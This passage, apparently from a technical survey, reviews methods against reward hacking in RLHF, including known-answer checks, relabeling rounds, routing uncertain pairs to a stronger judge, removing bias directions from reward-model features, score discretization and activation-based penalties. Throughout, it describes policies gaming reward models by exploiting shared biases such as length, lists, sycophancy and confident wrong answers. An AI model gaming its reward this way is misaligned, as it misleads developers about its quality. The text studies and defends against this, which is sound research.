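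Combining reward models from different families can expose an error only if at least one model doesn't make it. Even then, the error can go unnoticed if the developer disregards that model's score. *Judging the Judges* (2026), on training with several language-model judges, warns that discarding the responses on which judges disagree most could remove cases in which only one judge correctly identifies a safety problem.

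Giving the evaluator known answers worked much better than adding more evaluators. With correct answers for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and even 1% prevented most of the decline. The logarithm probably helps this 1% outweigh the other 99%. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 100% gains only 0.05 points, while a drop to 0.1% on a checked prompt loses 6.9 points, which is 0.07 per prompt when averaged over all prompts.

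A known answer can expose an error that every evaluator makes, because it doesn't depend on their scores. However, the experiment covered only grade-school math, and there is no known answer for whether a summary is helpful.

### Fresh labels on the policy's responses

New labels can also reveal errors that the whole ensemble shares. When Wolf and colleagues labeled each new policy's responses and retrained the reward model, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Beyond about 200 nats of drift, gold reward fell below zero for the first-round policies but stayed positive for later ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and the distributions of proxy and gold reward still diverged at high drift.

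Relabeling corrected the reward model more easily than it corrected the policy. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original supervised policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data.

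The choice of responses to compare also matters. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in each new comparison from the latest policy. If a policy uses an exploit in a share *p* of its answers, a fraction 2*p*(1−*p*) of these comparisons will be between a response with the exploit and one without it. That fraction is 15% at *p* = 8%, half at *p* = 50%, and zero at *p* = 100%, where the labels provide no information about whether the exploit is good or bad. Pairing each new response with one from the reference policy would avoid this.

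New labels can correct an error that all the reward models share only if the labeler doesn't make the same error. The labeler couldn't make it in this experiment, because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results. Human labelers may share some errors and not others. Annotators in Eisenstein and colleagues' data had no preference for lists, so new comparisons would probably have removed the reward models' bonus for lists. The annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, so new labels would at best have reduced the bonus for length to match that preference.

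### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A large reasoning model can often judge responses better than a reward model, but it is too slow to judge every response during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore used one only where the reward model seemed unsure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare two responses and to estimate how far each pair lay from its training data. They sent pairs whose estimated distance exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

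On the style test RM-Bench, the small model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The judge alone reached 88.1%. The 6.2-point gap comes from pairs that were not sent to the judge because the small model's uncertainty about them was low.

The gains in training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when uncertainty routing sent the judge about 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when random routing sent it a similar number. Random routing with fewer calls scored 26.5%, lower than using no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

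Routing can't catch the reward model's confident errors, however good the judge is. If disagreement within an ensemble triggers routing, it misses every error that all the members share. Xu, Lu and colleagues instead use distance from the training data as the trigger, which could flag a response that an ensemble would unanimously overrate, but only if the response is unlike the training data.

A small random audit would cover this gap. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in half its answers, and the developer sends a random 100 of 10,000 pairs to the judge. In about 50 of those pairs, only one response will have the exploit, which is enough to reveal a consistent conflict between the judge and the reward model. An audit this small would barely change the reward, so the developer would still have to retrain or repair the reward model. The judge could also share the error, since strong models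 often make the same mistakes.

### Repairing the bias itself

Once a developer knows about a bias, there is no need for reward models to disagree about it. Fein and colleagues remove it from the reward model's internal features. They collect pairs of responses that differ only in the unwanted property, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The difference between the two groups' average features, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p*. They then subtract the part of each response's feature vector *h* that lies along it:

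$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The reward model scores *h*′ instead of *h*. This reduced the biases related to length, expressions of doubt and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. The change reduced the preference for confident wrong answers even though all five models shared it. Afterward, each model preferred the direct answer on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged answer on those it got wrong.

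The method can only target a bias that someone has already identified and written contrasting examples for. It also did little against sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, or against preferences for particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suspect that these depend on context in ways that a single direction can't capture. Correcting a bias can also go too far. The newer reward models that penalized long answers had been trained on data meant to remove a preference for length, and they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

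Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose a fix that doesn't require identifying the bias. They use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the noise in a reward model's scores, then give the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to distinguish. On a question asking for a 2019 Wimbledon champion, one popular reward model gave correct answers scores from −1.3 to −19.3 and a wrong answer −18.8. A policy can learn to optimize for such meaningless differences. When Viswanathan and colleagues mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious reward for style, grouping the scores kept the policy from following instructions less well to earn more style reward.

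Grouping responses can neutralize a small bonus that every ensemble member gives, because it works whether or not the members agree. But it doesn't detect the bonus, and a bonus large enough to move a response into a higher group still has an effect.

Another approach is to look for signs of hacking inside the policy instead of the reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured how much the total size of the policy's internal activations shrinks in its final layer. This shrinkage grew during PPO and was especially large for responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward for any change in this shrinkage. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time and a policy trained with a KL penalty 11% of the time. When the comparison was with a policy trained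 using a worst-case ensemble, the figures were 48% and 15%.

This signal could expose an error shared by every reward model, provided that exploiting the error changes the policy's activations in the same way. Miao and colleagues prove a link between the shrinkage and responses that are less relevant to the prompt, so the signal may catch repetitive or evasive answers. It might miss a relevant answer with needless lists or a confident false claim. GPT-4 both identified the hacking and chose the winners in these comparisons, so exploits that GPT-4 rates highly could have gone unnoticed in both.
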